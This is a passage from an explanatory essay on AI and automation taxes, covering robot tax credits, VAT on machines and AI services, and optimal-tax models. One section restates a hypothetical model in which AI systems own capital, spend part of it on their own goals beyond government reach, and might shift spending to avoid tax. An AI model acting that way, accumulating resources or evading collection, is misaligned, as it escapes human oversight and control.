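A payroll tax cut is simpler to run, but the last reform in the table would nearly eliminate a tax that brings in more than a third of federal revenue. To avoid borrowing, a government would have to collect the money from capital, a point on which Avent, Abbott and Acemoglu agree. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, objects to Gates's robot and token tax but, according to Fortune (2026), is "perfectly fine" with proposals to tax the very rich more.

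Another weakness of ending expensing as a response to AI is that businesses could still deduct their spending on tokens in full, as a running cost. The change would reach AI mainly through providers' data centres, whose tax breaks two Senate Democrats have already proposed to remove. According to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, the Tax Foundation defends expensing on grounds of neutrality, while Wamhoff and colleagues oppose it on the same grounds. The Tax Foundation wants businesses to recover all investment costs in the same way, and expensing does let a firm deduct a machine immediately, as it deducts wages. Wamhoff and colleagues want firms to deduct a machine only as it wears out, which would restore some tax on the income it earns. Their position is stronger if taxes on workers' pay are included in the comparison, but slower write-offs would make machines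 more expensive without reducing the cost of hiring.

### What happened when tax breaks changed

Studies of American write-offs mostly find that employment rises where tax breaks for machines are most generous. One such break, bonus depreciation, lets firms deduct an extra share of a machine's price in the first year. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato found that investment rose by 3.3% more and employment by 2% more in counties whose businesses gained a lot from it than in counties whose businesses gained little, with no change in wages. Zwick and a co-author found that firms that bought more equipment because of the break also spent more on wages. Some workers can lose out, however. Tuzel and Zhang found that firms that responded to the tax break employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones.

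These write-offs cover delivery vans and drills as well as robots, and a firm that buys another van needs another driver. Evidence on robots alone is more relevant. *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) studied a Japanese tax incentive for productive equipment and found that eligible firms installed more robots. Firms that adopted robots also added workers within one to three years.

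South Korea had long let firms subtract part of the price of automated equipment from their tax bills. From 2018, it cut this credit from 5% to 3% of the price for medium-sized firms and from 3% to 1% for large ones, while small firms kept 7%. A medium-sized firm that bought a $100,000 robot would therefore pay $2,000 more tax than before. According to *Don't tax the robot* (The Korea Times, 2025), which opposes taxing robots, some people saw the change, announced in 2017, as the start of a robot tax.

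Braun and four co-authors studied the cut using data from 2014 to 2021 (*Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, 2026). After the cut, Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots relative to the same industries in Japan. Within Korea, robot installations fell most in industries where many firms had lost part of the credit. The researchers had no robot data for individual firms, so they compared total investment in fixed assets at affected firms and at similar small firms that kept the full credit. Affected firms reduced this investment by about 3 percentage points of their total assets.

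A 30% fall is a very large response to a price increase of about 2%. Braun cites research showing a similarly strong reaction, in which losing a 40% first-year write-off, worth slightly less than two points of credit, reduced investment by 17% to 20%. But the Korean government also raised other taxes on large companies and wealthy shareholders at the same time, which may have discouraged investment generally. Installations had already started to fall in 2017, even though firms had a reason to buy early that year to claim the higher credit. The credit cut probably explains some of the fall in robots, but perhaps not all.

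Employment did not change significantly across all affected firms. It rose by about 4% at the older and larger ones, which usually find it easier to raise money. Their wage bills barely changed, which suggests that most of the new jobs were poorly paid. These firms kept investing about as much as before, and their sales and profits improved, a sign that the old credit had led them to buy robots of little value. Firms with less access to finance cut investment by about 5 percentage points of assets and did not add workers. A separate study of the reform by Kang and colleagues found 3.8% more jobs at firms with revenue between 50 billion and 200 billion won (roughly $40 million to $150 million), and lower earnings per worker.

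Machine use and employment rose together in the American and Japanese studies, while some Korean firms replaced robots with workers. The Korean results fit the idea of so-so automation best, since the firms that hired more people also became more profitable. Even in Korea, a tax on machines had no measurable effect on jobs at firms that were short of cash, and it reduced their investment.

These comparisons don't measure the effect on a whole economy, because a firm that automates can take customers from one that does not. *Tax not the robots* cites studies from Canada, France and Spain in which firms with robots hired more people while their rivals shrank. In some cases the rivals lost more jobs than the firms with robots gained. Katz cites French research in which automation increased employment in industries that compete with foreign producers but not in others. A tax on machines in industries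 with foreign competition could reduce employment at home if customers switched to foreign suppliers.

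## Does VAT already tax robots and AI?

The tax gap between workers and machines would matter less if machines were already heavily taxed. In most countries outside the United States they seem to be, because value-added tax (VAT) is due on robots and AI subscriptions, as it is on shoes. Bloomberg Government describes one camp in the debate that would tax AI with existing tools such as VAT instead of creating new ones.

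A business adds VAT to the price of what it sells and sends that money to the tax office after subtracting the VAT it paid on its own purchases, a deduction known as an input credit. According to the European Commission's *VAT for businesses*, this makes the tax neutral for businesses, however many firms a product passes through, and the final consumer bears it.

### A robot on a VAT return

Suppose the VAT rate is 20%. A maker sells a robot to a furniture factory for €100,000 plus €20,000 VAT. The factory uses it to make furniture, which it sells to households for €300,000 plus €60,000 VAT. The alternative is to hire workers, whose wages carry no VAT. Leaving out the wood and other purchases, the sums are:

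| | Robot | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| VAT the robot maker sends to the tax office | €20,000 | None |
| VAT the factory charges households | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| VAT the factory reclaims | €20,000 | None |
| VAT the factory sends to the tax office | €40,000 | €60,000 |
| Total for the government | €60,000 | €60,000 |

Governments do charge VAT on machinery, but the factory gets the money back, so the robot costs it €100,000. If the workers would cost €105,000, the factory buys the robot, whatever the VAT rate. The households pay the €60,000 whether workers or a robot made their chairs. VAT taxes what people consume and does not affect the factory's choice between workers and a robot.

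The credit returns the €20,000 of VAT that the factory paid on the robot, so it is not a subsidy. The factory reclaims nothing on wages because it paid no VAT on them.

A firm can claim the whole VAT credit when it buys a machine, often before it has paid the bill, according to the European Commission's *VAT Deductions*. If the credit is larger than the VAT the firm owes, an EU country may either refund the difference or make the firm carry it forward to the next period. If the country makes firms carry it forward, a start-up that bought €1 million of robots before it had any customers could wait a long time for its €200,000 credit.

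In poorer countries, VAT in practice departs further from the rules. *Efficiency Aspects of the Value Added Tax* (De Mooij, Hebous and Keen, 2025) reports that many firms in developing countries do not claim credits they are entitled to, and that governments often fail to refund exporters in full. A firm that never gets credit for the VAT on its machines ends up paying tax on them. Almunia, Brockmeyer and colleagues, who studied firms' tax records, warn that VAT may lose its advantages where it does not work as the textbook describes.

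### Refusing the refund on purpose

A government could turn VAT into an automation tax by refusing the credit for machines that replace people. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence and Robots* (Chand, Kostić and Reis, 2020) lists this among several proposals. In the example, the factory would pay €120,000 for the robot, and the government would collect €80,000 in total. Workers who cost €105,000 would keep their jobs because they would be cheaper than the robot. The tax office already has the invoices, so it would need no new forms, but it would have to decide which purchases count as automation.

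Under EU law, a member state may exclude capital goods from the VAT credit only for cyclical economic reasons and after consulting the VAT Committee, an advisory body of the Commission and national governments. A permanent robot tax that worked by denying the credit would probably not qualify.

Chand and colleagues also describe a proposal by Sam Mitha to charge a higher VAT rate to businesses with high turnover per employee. Among the firms it targets, the higher rate would affect only those that sell to consumers or other customers who cannot reclaim VAT. If the furniture factory sold to hotels and had to charge 25%, the hotels would reclaim the larger amount and the factory would lose no sales. The higher rate would also apply to businesses such as fuel wholesalers, which have few staff and high sales whether or not they have automated anything.

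### Hospitals, banks and schools

Some organisations cannot reclaim VAT, so the machines they buy are taxed. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2006/112/EC* (2006), the EU's main VAT law, obliges member states to exempt hospital and medical care. Most financial and insurance services are also exempt, and education often is. An exempt organisation charges its customers no VAT but usually cannot recover the VAT on what it buys. The European Commission's *VAT Exemptions* gives the example of a public post office, which pays VAT on its vans and post boxes and recovers this "hidden" VAT through the price of postage. Zero-rating, which some countries apply to books, is more generous because the seller charges no VAT but can still reclaim the VAT on its purchases.

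Suppose a hospital can either buy AI transcription software for €100,000 before VAT or keep medical secretaries who cost €110,000. An ordinary company would buy the software, but the hospital would pay €120,000 for it, so keeping the secretaries is cheaper. VAT therefore already taxes automation in exempt organisations, at the full standard rate. It also taxes outsourcing, because the hospital would pay VAT on a typing agency's fees but not on its own staff's salaries.

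The hospital's unrecoverable VAT narrows the tax gap between machine and worker, but the government usually still takes less from the machine. VAT makes up 17% of the €120,000 that the hospital would spend on software, while taxes on an average worker's pay make up almost half of the employer's cost in Germany and 29% in Britain.

Many organisations are partly exempt, so they can reclaim only some of the VAT they pay. The Commission gives the example of a business that buys a computer installation for €200,000 plus €40,000 VAT and uses it 60% for taxed sales. It reclaims €24,000, and the €16,000 it cannot reclaim adds 8% to the price. It then corrects the claim every year for five years, repaying €320 when taxed use falls to 56% in the second year and getting €400 back when taxed use rises to 65% in the third. The same rules would apply to a bank's AI servers. Britain has similar rules, and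 the *VAT Partial Exemption Guidance* from HMRC, the UK tax authority, counts the VAT that a business cannot recover as part of its tax burden.

Cnossen (2020) calculates in *Modernizing the European VAT* that about 60% of the potential Dutch VAT base is exempt. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Exempt from VAT is not the same as free from VAT* puts the Swedish share at 40% and attributes delays in buying IT systems and equipment for welfare services to hidden VAT. Svenskt Näringsliv is a business lobby with an interest in lower taxes, but the hospital example would lead us to expect such delays.

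Banks can also make the service themselves. *VAT Treatment of the Financial Services*, an economics paper, models banks that produce IT services in-house to avoid paying unrecoverable VAT on an outside supplier's. A bank that bought from an AI provider would pay VAT on the full price, including the provider's staff costs and profit. If the bank's own programmers ran an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), it would pay VAT only on the servers and electricity. EU countries can limit this advantage by treating services that a business supplies to itself as taxable sales.

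The hidden tax also spreads to other businesses. A European Commission training course explains that a bank's business customers bear the VAT embedded in its charges as if they were final consumers, because there is no VAT on the invoice to reclaim. Cnossen estimates that exemptions cost the economy about half a percent of GDP, but De Mooij and colleagues write that little is known about the size of the damage.

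The VAT that Kenyan banks could not recover rose from 10.5% of all the taxes they bore in 2017 to 14.1% in 2018, according to PwC Kenya's *Irrecoverable VAT*. PwC thinks spending on technology is the most likely reason, but that spending grew by only 4%, too little to explain a rise of a third.

### How VAT reaches AI services

VAT already applies to most AI that people pay for. HMRC's British guidance, *VAT rules for supplies of digital services to consumers*, defines a digital service as one delivered automatically over the internet with minimal human involvement. HMRC does not list chatbots as an example, but a paid chatbot fits the definition. If a subscription costs a British consumer £20 a month, £3.33 of that is VAT.

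The tax is due where the consumer lives, so having no office in Britain does not exempt an American provider. HMRC's *Place of supply of services (VAT Notice 741A)* sets no minimum turnover for foreign sellers, who may have to register from their first sale. Sellers work out where customers live from evidence such as billing addresses, bank details and phone numbers. If someone subscribes through an app store, the store usually has to account for the VAT. A provider selling to consumers across the EU can register in one member state and declare all its EU sales there. Every member state must set a standard rate of at least 15%.

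These rules sometimes treat people and machines differently. A British student who pays a foreign provider for a fully automated course owes UK VAT. If a human tutor in New York teaches the same student by video, HMRC treats the lesson as taking place where the tutor's business is, so no UK VAT is due. Exam marking is likewise taxed where the student lives if it is automated, but where the marker works if a person does it. VAT therefore favours the foreign human tutor over the automated course, but only because foreign tutors are harder to tax.

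VAT on **sales to businesses** raises almost nothing directly. When a British company buys £100,000 of tokens from an American provider, it declares the £20,000 of VAT itself, under a rule called the reverse charge, and normally reclaims it on the same return. A British bank would also declare £20,000 but be unable to reclaim most of it. A freelance translator who earns too little to register for VAT has no VAT number, so the provider will normally charge VAT as it would to a consumer.

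**Free chatbots** are the hardest case, because there is no price to tax. Some tax officials argue that users pay with their personal data. In the EU VAT Committee's *Guidelines resulting from the 111th meeting of 30 November 2018* (2019), the members agreed unanimously that a person who lets an online service use such data in exchange for access is not making a taxable sale. The guidelines left open whether the company is making one. Italian tax authorities have since audited Meta and X and concluded that both should have charged VAT on free accounts, because access in return for data is barter, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Italy's Tax Authorities Target Free Online Services for VAT*.

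Italy asked the EU VAT Committee whether VAT is due when users get a free online service and provide their data. VATupdate's *EU VAT Committee WP 1118* (2025) summarises the Commission's answer. If everyone gets the same free service, there is no direct link between data and service, and no VAT is due. If users who share less data get a worse service, there may be a link, but the tax office would have to judge each case and value the data. A paid service is clearly taxable. A chatbot that let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, with no loss of features, would probably escape VAT, while one that reserved its best model for people who shared their conversations might not. Ashurst's *The EU VAT Committee's response to Italy on “Free” Tech services* also stresses the need to judge each case. The committee's guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's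 *VAT Committee* page, so countries could end up with different rules.

**When a firm runs AI for itself**, it does not sell the tokens, so there is normally no VAT on them. An ordinary firm reclaims the VAT on its servers and electricity. A household that runs an open-weight model on a home computer pays VAT on the computer and the electricity, and cannot reclaim it.

### American sales taxes

The United States is the only major economy without a VAT. Most states instead have a retail sales tax, which is meant to apply once, when a consumer buys something. But businesses also pay it on many of their own purchases and cannot claim it back. De Mooij and colleagues cite two estimates, made twenty years apart, that business purchases provide about 40% of state sales tax revenue.

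At a 5% rate, the furniture factory would pay $5,000 on a $100,000 robot, and households would pay $15,000 on $300,000 of furniture. The state would collect $20,000, compared with $15,000 if workers had made the furniture. A sales tax can therefore be a small tax on automation, though it applies equally to office chairs. Ramzanali lists sales tax exemptions among the tax breaks that have helped to fund the AI boom, so a state may tax a small firm's computers but not a data centre's.

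De Mooij and colleagues cite studies of what happens when governments stop taxing business purchases in this way. Investment in machinery and equipment rose by 17% in Canadian provinces that replaced a sales tax with a VAT, although total revenue stayed about the same. In China, service firms that moved from a turnover tax to VAT in 2012 increased their sales by 12% and employed significantly more people. These results suggest that unrecoverable tax discourages firms from buying machines, but not that removing it reduces employment at the firms affected, though some of the extra sales may have come from competitors.

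### Would a token tax on consumers add anything?

Korinek and Lockwood point out that a token tax exempting businesses, like the one they favour, is a consumption tax. In a country with VAT, it would amount to a higher VAT rate on AI. A 3% token tax on the British subscription would raise the price from £20 to £20.60, because VAT would apply to the token tax as well. A VAT rate of 23.6% would result in the same price.

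In a country with ten million such subscribers, the token tax would add a modest £72 million a year, including the VAT charged on it, to the £400 million in VAT already collected from them. Enache estimates in *How Smart Policy Can Unlock VAT's Revenue Potential* that EU countries could raise €773 billion by ending reduced VAT rates and some exemptions, a third more than VAT raises now. Shoppers would pay much of that, which is why governments have kept the reduced rates. But ending exemptions would also give exempt organisations their credits back, so hospitals and banks would no longer pay more than other firms for machines.

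A consumer token tax would do more in the United States, which has no federal VAT. It could also cover free chatbots in any country if it were a fixed amount per token. Providers would then have to absorb the tax, limit free use or start charging.

Taxing AI more heavily than other consumption needs a separate justification. De Mooij and colleagues say that, in theory, governments should set higher rates on things people enjoy in their free time and lower rates on things that help them do paid work, such as childcare. This offsets some of the discouragement to work that other taxes cause. An AI assistant can fall into either group, because people use it both to write stories for fun and to finish household paperwork before a shift. De Mooij and colleagues doubt that anyone knows enough about demand to set such rates well. Korinek and Lockwood think different rates will become easier to justify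 as labour matters less to the economy, and suggest that governments could tax digital services more because they are easy to monitor.

A narrow tax might come partly out of AI providers' profits. Studies cited by de Mooij and colleagues find that shops pass on changes in the standard VAT rate almost in full, but that only about 30% of changes in reduced rates in the eurozone were passed on to prices. Much of this evidence comes from tax cuts on things like restaurant meals and haircuts, and firms seem to pass on increases more fully than cuts. AI providers would therefore probably pass on more of a new tax than restaurants did of a tax cut.

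### What VAT leaves out

Businesses reclaim the VAT on their purchases, so it gives them no reason to delay layoffs. VAT doesn't offset payroll tax either, because it makes work less rewarding, much as an income tax does. A worker who takes home €30,000 and spends it all at 20% VAT gets goods worth €25,000 before tax. Moving taxes from payrolls to VAT would therefore only partly close the tax gap between workers and machines. It would help to the extent that pensioners, people living on savings and owners of profitable companies paid more of the total.

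VAT reaches part of the profits of AI companies, despite the common objection that it cannot. De Mooij and colleagues show that the VAT base, which is sales minus all purchases including machines, equals wages plus economic rent. Economic rent is profit above the normal return, the minimum that investors require. Suppose a shareholder has €120 to spend, of which €20 would be VAT. If the shareholder invests it at a normal return of 5% and spends €126 a year later, the VAT is €21, which is worth €20 today, so the normal return goes untaxed. If the investment doubles in value instead, the VAT is €40, so the government collects more from the exceptional profit, but only when the shareholder spends it.

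Shareholders of an American AI company who spend their profits in the United States pay no French VAT, even if the profits came from French customers. Profits that the company reinvests in data centres also produce no VAT until someone spends the proceeds on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood describe a hypothetical future in which AI systems run companies and reinvest most of what they earn, with little going to human consumption. VAT would then raise little, and they suggest that governments might need to tax the build-up of resources directly.

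### The burden on poorer households

VAT takes a larger share of poorer households' income because they spend more of it. Suppose one household spends all of its €20,000 income and another spends €60,000 out of €100,000. With 20% VAT on everything, the first pays €3,333, or 17% of its income, and the second pays €10,000, or 10%. People who lose their jobs to automation would still pay VAT, so they would help fund their own support.

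The comparison exaggerates the difference over a lifetime, because the richer household will eventually spend some of its savings on purchases that carry VAT. De Mooij and colleagues add that spending can be a better guide to how well off people are than a single year's income. For example, an 80-year-old has less need to save than a 30-year-old with the same income. Neither point makes VAT easier to pay for a household that cannot cover this month's bills.

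Lower VAT rates on necessities are a weak way to help poorer households, because richer households buy food too and shops may keep part of the saving. Cash payments work better. If the government raised VAT from 20% to 23% and purchases did not change, the poorer household would pay €500 more and the richer one €1,500 more. Paying each household €500 would leave the poorer one no worse off, and the government would keep half of the €2,000 it raised. De Mooij and colleagues similarly argue that Britain could charge full VAT on food, protect the poor and still have a lot of revenue left over.

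Governments can also build the compensation into the tax. De la Feria and Swistak, in *Designing a Progressive VAT* (2024), propose giving poorer shoppers a rebate when they buy something. Korinek and Lockwood mention a different consumption tax, under which each household would pay progressive rates on its income minus its net savings. That could tax the richest spenders much more heavily than VAT does, but the tax office would need to know how much every household saved.

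## Is it efficient to tax machines used in production?

VAT leaves a factory's robots untaxed, and economic theory gives a reason to keep them untaxed. In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that a government should not tax what firms buy from one another, even if its other taxes discourage people from working and spending. This principle, called production efficiency, is that taxes should not change how firms combine workers, machines and materials.

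Suppose the furniture factory can make its chairs with a robot for €100,000 or with workers for €105,000. If the government puts a 10% tax on robots, the factory hires the workers instead and the government collects nothing. The chairs now cost €5,000 more to make. If the factory adds this to its prices, its customers are €5,000 worse off. A tax on chairs that raised €5,000 would have cost them the same, and the government would have had the money to spend or give to the workers. In the proof, the government can bring about any set of prices and wages that households face by taxing what they buy and earn, so a tax on firms' inputs adds only waste.

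The theorem also changes how to view the tax gap between workers and machines. If the robot's whole price went to the wages of the people who build it, both ways of making chairs would carry the same tax, and the robot would still use less labour. But part of the price goes to investors, whose income governments usually tax more lightly. A government following the theorem would correct this by changing the tax on investors' income, without taxing the factory's purchases.

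The theorem needs strong assumptions. Costinot and Werning explain in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2022) that it holds only if the government can either pay each person a different lump sum or tax every good and every kind of work at its own rate. The theorem also assumes competitive firms, no untaxed pure profits, and production that harms nobody else. Most economists who defend a robot tax start by dropping one of these assumptions.

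### How a tax on business purchases piles up

A sawmill sells timber to a workshop for €100, the workshop sells a table to a shop for €200, and the shop sells it to a household for €300. With a 10% tax on every sale, they owe €10, €20 and €30, or €60 in total. A firm that owned all three would make one taxable sale and owe €30. If the separate firms passed the tax on at each stage, the total would be about €64, because the workshop and the shop would pay tax on the tax already included in their costs. A 10% VAT would collect €30 whether the firms were separate or merged.

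A tax on AI revenue could pile up in the same way. If a developer sold tokens to a software company, which used them to build an assistant for lawyers, both companies would owe tax on the value of the tokens. A developer that sold its own legal assistant would owe that tax only once. Start-ups that build on other companies' models would therefore bear more tax than the largest AI firms on the same product.

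### Workers the tax office cannot tell apart

No government can tax every kind of work at a separate rate. Governments can usually observe what people earn but not what they could earn, which limits how much they can redistribute.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns $20 an hour and an engineer earns $40. The warehouse worker makes $800 in a 40-hour week, and the government wants to top up that income. But an engineer could work 20 hours, also earn $800 and collect the same top-up. The more generous the top-up is, the more engineers will cut their hours.

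A robot tax can loosen this limit by changing wages before tax. Robots replace warehouse workers and make engineers more productive, so a tax that reduces the number of robots raises warehouse pay and lowers engineers' pay. If hourly wages moved to $22 for warehouse workers and $38 for engineers, an engineer would have to work 23 hours to match the warehouse worker's $880. Engineers would be less tempted to cut their hours, and the government could afford a larger top-up. The government has to weigh this gain against the cost of making chairs with more expensive labour. The argument fails if the two kinds of workers are interchangeable, because robots would then move both wages together.

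Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, put this argument into a model of the US economy. People choose a routine or non-routine occupation before they start work and cannot change it during their 40-year careers. A robot is anything that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive. In the model, the best policy is to tax robots while routine workers who chose their jobs before the change are still in the labour force, and to cut the tax to zero once they retire. Helping routine workers too generously would give young people, who can still choose an occupation, less reason to train for non-routine work.

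In a December 2020 draft, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro put the best tax at 5.1% of a robot's price in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after. Their summary for the economics website VoxEU gives 7%, 3% and 1%. The tax is not meant to replace lost wage taxes, because automation increases total tax revenue in their model.

A government would find it hard to follow this plan, because in every later decade it could help the routine workers of the day by taxing robots again. Young people who expected that would have less reason to train for non-routine work. The plan also relies on machines making non-routine jobs more valuable, and in the model everyone eventually has such a job. If AI replaced engineers as well, training for another occupation would offer much less protection, and the case for ending the tax on schedule would be weaker.

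Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, models routine workers as earning less than non-routine professionals but more than non-routine manual workers. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between routine workers and professionals but widens the one between routine and manual workers, so the best policy can be a tax or a subsidy. He finds that a subsidy is best while robots are expensive and a tax is best once they are cheap. But adjusting income tax achieves most of the benefit, and taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing.

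Costinot and Werning show that the best tax depends on how much robots change wages at each level of the income distribution. Economists can measure this without modeling how robots work. Their evidence includes a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which found that robots lowered US wages by about 0.4% between 1990 and 2007. In their April 2022 draft, Costinot and Werning calculate a tax of 3.78% to 6.42%. The published range is 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an article from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where both economists work. Werning told Dizikes that people who imagine a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

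The published version of *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) adds that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises. The tax depends on the effect of one more robot, and Costinot expects that effect to shrink once robots are common. For the same reason, the best tariff on imports that compete with American workers is at most about 0.1%. Chinese imports affected wages about as much as robots did, but Americans spent far more on them, so each dollar spent on imports affected wages less. If AI changed relative wages as much as robots did and firms spent ten times as much on it, by this logic the best tax would be roughly a tenth of the size.

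### Workers who cannot borrow

In the models so far, the reason for a tax is to redistribute income. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that a tax can be worthwhile even for a government that does not care about equality. Displaced workers usually recover part of their income after they retrain or find new jobs, but until then they may run out of savings and be unable to borrow against their future pay.

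Suppose a project would cost displaced workers $100 in wages this year and add $110 to the economy next year. For a firm that can borrow at 5%, the $110 is worth about $105 today, so the project is profitable. A worker who is behind on rent might need $130 next year to make up for losing $100 now. The project would leave that worker worse off even if they received the entire $110. Firms do not take this into account, so they automate too quickly.

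In a model that Beraja and Zorzi fitted to the US economy, the best tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over ten years and falls to almost nothing by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway, compared with 16 without it. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while workers in other occupations lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%, compared with 4% in Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 working paper, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on how they set up the model. The gain is larger if workers have less money they can access quickly.

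A government that gave displaced workers enough money to live on would not need the tax. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 per displaced worker to help them as much as the tax does. The total cost would far exceed the US budget for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Their case for a tax is therefore strongest where governments are unwilling to pay for generous support.

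### When AI replaces office workers

Robots mostly replaced people in the middle or lower half of the pay scale, but AI may replace better-paid workers. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, assume that ordinary machines raise the pay of office workers relative to manual workers and that AI lowers it. In their model, while office workers are paid more, AI narrows the gap, so the government should subsidise AI and tax ordinary machines. Once AI has pushed office pay down so far that office workers start to consider manual jobs, the government should instead tax AI and subsidise ordinary machines and manual work. Adding a universal basic income would not change these conclusions.

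People in the model cannot switch occupations. The reversal happens when manual workers become the group with a reason to earn less so they can collect support meant for others, like the engineers in the earlier example. Growiec and his co-authors say this point could come soon, but they do not estimate when or calculate any tax rates. Office workers still earn more on average than manual workers in most rich countries, so for now the argument seems to favour a subsidy. Supporters of a token tax who worry about laid-off programmers would have to show that programmers now need help more than cleaners do.

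### Tax what people consume first

Korinek and Lockwood expect two stages if AI becomes able to do almost all work. In the first, wages shrink but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They argue that governments should then tax consumption, including tokens, robot cleaning and other AI services that households buy, but not the compute and robots that firms own, which are capital.

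They object to taxing the normal return on capital because that tax grows heavier the longer people save. Suppose savings earn 5% a year and the government takes a fifth of the return. After one year, $100 grows to $104 instead of $105, a loss of 1%. After 30 years, it grows to $324 instead of $432, a loss of 25%. A consumption tax at a constant rate takes the same share whenever people spend their money.

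A consumption tax also reaches people who own a lot of capital. Korinek and Lockwood show that a 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth. If wages disappeared, the part that falls on wealth would remain. They calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% would replace all current US taxes.

Evasion and other practical problems limit how high such a tax can go. If that tax has reached its limit and wealth is very unequal, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on the normal return. Their proof that taxing the normal return is otherwise a mistake assumes that people can borrow freely. Beraja and Zorzi drop that assumption.

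*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) finds that a consumption tax improves welfare more than taxes on capital income, low-skilled wages or robots. It compares them in a model of the United States, changing one tax at a time and giving any extra revenue to low-skilled workers. The best robot tax is zero unless machines become much better substitutes for low-skilled workers. The comparison covers only the long run, after the economy has adjusted, so it cannot show whether a temporary tax would help.

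Growiec and his co-authors take a different view in a later paper, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). They expect compute and robots to become the bottleneck in a fully automated economy, so that nearly all income goes to whoever owns them. They would therefore tax capital to fund a basic income, or give everyone a share of the capital. But they deliberately leave out how people decide how much to save, which Korinek and Lockwood's objection to taxing capital depends on.

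### When AI systems use the resources themselves

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems reinvest most of what they earn, so VAT raises little. A similar problem would arise if a few owners had everything they wanted and reinvested the rest. Governments would then have to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing forest, where cutting more trees now leaves fewer to grow.

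In this model, an AI system owns all the capital, K. In a year this becomes A × K, including the machines that are still working. The AI system spends part of it on its own goals, and the government cannot tax that part. The government takes a share t of the remaining share, g, and people live on the proceeds. They consume t × g × A × K this year, which leaves (1−t) × g × A × K as capital for next year.

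A higher tax gives people more now and less in every later year. Korinek and Lockwood assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, and that each year counts b times as much as the one before. Adding up all future years, the part of people's well-being that depends on the tax is proportional to:

ln(t) + (b / (1−b)) × ln(1−t)

Setting the derivative to zero gives t = 1−b. Economists often assume that b is about 0.96, so the best tax is about 4% a year, roughly the rate at which people discount the future. The best tax doesn't depend on A or g because they multiply consumption by the same amount whatever the tax rate.

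This 4% tax applies to the whole stock of capital, so it is much heavier than a 4% tax on profit. If $100 of capital becomes $120 after a year, the tax takes $4.80, or 24% of the growth. The 4% figure also depends on assuming logarithmic utility. Korinek and Lockwood say most evidence suggests that people are less willing than that implies to give up consumption now for more later. With a standard estimate of that willingness and the same 20% growth, the best tax is about 11%, which takes two thirds of the growth. If capital grew by 50% a year, their formula would give a 20% tax, because people who expect to be much richer later want more of the gains now.

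The calculation gives the AI system's own interests no weight, and in the model the system does not spend more on itself to avoid the tax. If it did, a lower rate would probably be better. The government must also be able to collect money from a system that owns all the capital. Korinek and Lockwood suggest building on corporate income tax, which already applies to taxpayers that are not people.

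### Costs that firms impose on others

Taxing a business input can make production more efficient if using it harms someone else. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after the British economist Arthur Pigou. This does not contradict Diamond and Mirrlees, who assumed there were no such harms.

Faivre and Cen review the harms that people attribute to AI, from higher water and electricity prices to misinformation and catastrophic risk, and argue that each tax should target a specific one. In Ohio, for example, the utility AEP told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A charge on data centres' use of the grid would address this more directly than a token tax, which would charge efficient and wasteful data centres the same amount per token. Faivre and Cen think that some harms, such as discrimination and loss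 of privacy, may not be suitable for taxation.

Job losses are harder to fit into this argument. When automation lowers wages, workers lose but employers and customers gain, so the economy as a whole need not be worse off. To show that firms automate too much, economists have to identify another problem, such as workers' inability to borrow. Acemoglu and his co-authors point to the lasting loss of earnings after people lose their jobs.

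*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that laid-off workers are also lost customers. In one of its examples, AI does a worker's job for 30% of the wage, so a firm paying $50,000 would save $35,000 a year. New jobs and benefits replace 30% of the worker's income, so the worker has $35,000 less and would have spent half of that on the industry's products. If the industry has 100 equal firms, the one that automated loses only $175 of the $17,500 in lost sales, and its competitors lose the rest.

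Each job is harder to automate than the one before. A firm keeps automating until the extra cost of fitting AI into the next job uses up nearly all of the $35,000 saving. If the firms could agree on a limit, they would stop when that cost reached $17,500 and automate about half as many jobs. None would keep the agreement, because each earns more by automating further, regardless of what the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would tax each automated job about $17,300 a year, which equals the part of the loss that the firm ignores. A monopolist would need no tax, since it would bear the whole loss. They conclude that this tax is the only policy they examine that removes the excess automation; the others include a basic income and higher capital taxes.

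The charge is more than the AI itself costs and far above the rates in the other models. It also depends heavily on what happens to the workers, and would fall to about $5,000 if they recovered 80% of their lost income.

A more basic weakness is that the model counts only profits and wages, so it leaves out what customers gain from lower prices. In its simplest version, firms always sell the same quantity of goods, and lost spending only lowers the price. That version also assumes that firm owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that some excess automation remains when owners spend part of their profits this way, but the problem must shrink as owners spend more. The model also does not include a central bank, which could cut interest rates if spending fell across the whole economy. It gives a reason to worry about very rapid layoffs, but its numbers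 are not a good guide to a tax rate.

Korinek and Lockwood describe another corrective argument, from Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, that a tax on robots can encourage inventors to work on tools that make workers more productive. This is useful when redistributing money directly is costly, and the argument could also apply to taxes on tokens and compute. Such a tax stops working once human labour has lost most of its value, so a government that wanted to try it would have to start early.

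### What a 5% tax would prevent

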